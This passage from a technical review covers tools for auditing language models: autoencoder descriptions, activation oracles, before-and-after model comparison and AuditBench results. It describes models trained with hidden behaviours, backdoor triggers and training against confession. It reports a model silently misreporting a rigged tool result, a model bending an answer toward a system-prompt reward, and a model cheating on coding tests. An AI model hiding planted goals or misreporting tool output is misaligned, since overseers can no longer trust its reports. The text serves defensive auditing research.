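The method's descriptions often contain invented details. One description of a passage about Korean history referred to a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more often true than names or quotations, and that true statements were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. False statements stayed about equally common throughout training.

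The researchers could check these statements against the text, but no text records what a model was thinking, so a claim that the model suspects a test could be invented too. They therefore checked whether the frequency of such claims changed as expected. The claims were more common on evaluations than in most ordinary use, became more common when they steered the model towards test awareness, and usually became less common when they made the prompts more realistic. These results support using the descriptions to compare prompts, but not treating how often the claims appear as the probability that a model has recognised a test.

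The method also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours. Each description is about 500 tokens, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would require generating about five million tokens. By comparison, the Jacobian lens needs one matrix multiplication per layer once its matrices have been calculated.

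### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle answers a question that the auditor chooses. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tune a copy of the model on about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about the instructions a model received, given its activations during a conversation;
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment is positive;
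- requests to predict the words just before or after the activations.

To query the oracle, a researcher writes a prompt with a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question. At each placeholder, the method adds an activation v from the model under study to the oracle's own activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

This scales the added activation to the size of the oracle's own. Training took 10 processor-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B.

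Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models trained to keep secrets. In one test, a model gave hints about a word that it would never say. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read the model's activations. In another test, where the model followed hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best such method scored 52%. In two of three such tests, the oracle matched or beat the best method that used only prompts.

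An oracle with 21% accuracy still gives the wrong word about four times out of five. Karvonen and colleagues note that their oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when they have little evidence, because they were not trained to express uncertainty. The question itself can also prompt a plausible answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewording changed scores by up to 10%.

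Another problem is that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, which adds little to reading the transcript (*Building Better Activation Oracles*, 2026). The secret-word test avoids this because the word isn't in the text. In a similar test, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about fictional people, then gave the oracles activations from prompts that contained only a person's name. Oracles for three open models recovered about 14% of the facts, compared with about 5% without the oracle training.

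Donnelly and colleagues could not reliably predict their model's test marker with either the lens or an oracle, even though they read the lens at the depths that Gurnee and colleagues recommend. So a tool that detects a planted secret can still miss that a model has recognized a test.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Comparing two versions of a model directs attention to what changed, whether or not the change affects the current answer. Write the activations after fine-tuning as

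h_after(x) = h_before(x) + δ(x)

Subtracting the two runs on the same prompt x leaves δ. Karvonen and colleagues did this with models fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. They passed the differences to an oracle with the request "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An auditing agent could usually name the subject of the fine-tuning from the oracle's answers, even when the prompt was harmless. It did about as well as an agent using an existing comparison method that had to be tuned separately for each task.

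On average, though, both methods revealed the subject of the advice but not that something was wrong with it. This was partly because the researchers had mixed ordinary conversations into the fine-tuning data, and most of the resulting models behaved normally on other subjects.

The baseline model determines what the comparison can find. If both models have a backdoor, it largely cancels out. The Gaperon triggers came from pretraining, so comparing a Gaperon model before and after fine-tuning wouldn't isolate them. Using an unrelated clean model as the baseline avoids that problem but introduces many harmless differences. Activation-matched fine-tuning aims to remove these by training the clean model to imitate the suspect model on ordinary prompts.

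A real developer's fine-tuning also changes far more than one behavior. The difference would include new manners, skills and refusals, and an auditor would have to separate those from anything harmful. If δ is zero on the prompts the auditor tries, the comparison can't show the change.

### Which tools help an auditor find a planted behaviour?

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared several tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia or a habit of inventing citations. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess.

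An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of an answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
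| Any of these three without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from automated audit conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools collected answers to many varied prompts written by a helper model, and didn't use activations. This is a direct way to look for behaviour that a single input doesn't activate. The same techniques gave no benefit without the helper.

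Five tools used activations: two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that learned from conversations with the same weaker training. On models with the stronger training, which explicitly penalised confessions, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Activation oracles and one kind of steering helped most, each beating ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

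One example of why the averages vary is a set of models that was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. In the version that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, ordinary chat revealed this scepticism in 1 run out of 16. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised that to 8 and an activation oracle to 14, but two of the prompt-writing tools raised it to 15.

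Another set of models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the activation tools helped the agent find this behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and oracles read activations from 50 generic prompts, which may never have triggered it. The tool that made the models write user messages revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker training, because the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic.

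AuditBench didn't test attribution graphs, the Jacobian lens or natural language autoencoders, so its results don't show how they compare with these tools. Gurnee and colleagues ran a smaller comparison in which an agent judged 18 claims about six transcripts. The agent did worse with the Jacobian lens than with a natural language autoencoder on two transcripts and about as well on the other four. The comparison favours the autoencoder, because the correct answers came largely from an earlier study that used it.

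The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model. But a stronger investigator might make better use of the same tools. Their agent used a sparse autoencoder and saw features about programming problems in a model that cheated on coding tests. It then asked the model generic coding questions and missed the cheating.

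### Output relevance as a check

Broader methods return more material that is irrelevant or false. At 25 words per position, the Jacobian lens gives 50,000 words for a 2,000-token transcript at a single layer. In AuditBench, steering models towards honesty often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating these false leads.

Causal tests can sort these leads after a broad search has found them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this approach when Claude Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's result. The correct answer to a sum was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions from the autoencoder suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool.

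An attribution graph supported this account of where the number came from. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, and they influenced the reply more than the feature for the tool's 92 did. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive, and the graph doesn't settle what the model intended.

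The researchers tested another description more directly. A system prompt rewarded even numbers, and the model gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when it was steered in a random direction. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and they couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

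A causal test can still give the wrong answer if the auditor measures the wrong output. Suppose the Jacobian lens returns "fictional" while the invoice-sorting model reads an invoice. Removing that direction may leave the chosen category unchanged, which would show only that sorting doesn't depend on it. The auditor should also give the model a suspicious invoice and the chance to report it, then compare the effect of removing the "fictional" direction with that of removing random directions of the same size. If the model stops reporting the invoice only when the "fictional" direction is removed, the lens has found something that the graph for the category correctly omits but the auditor needs to know.
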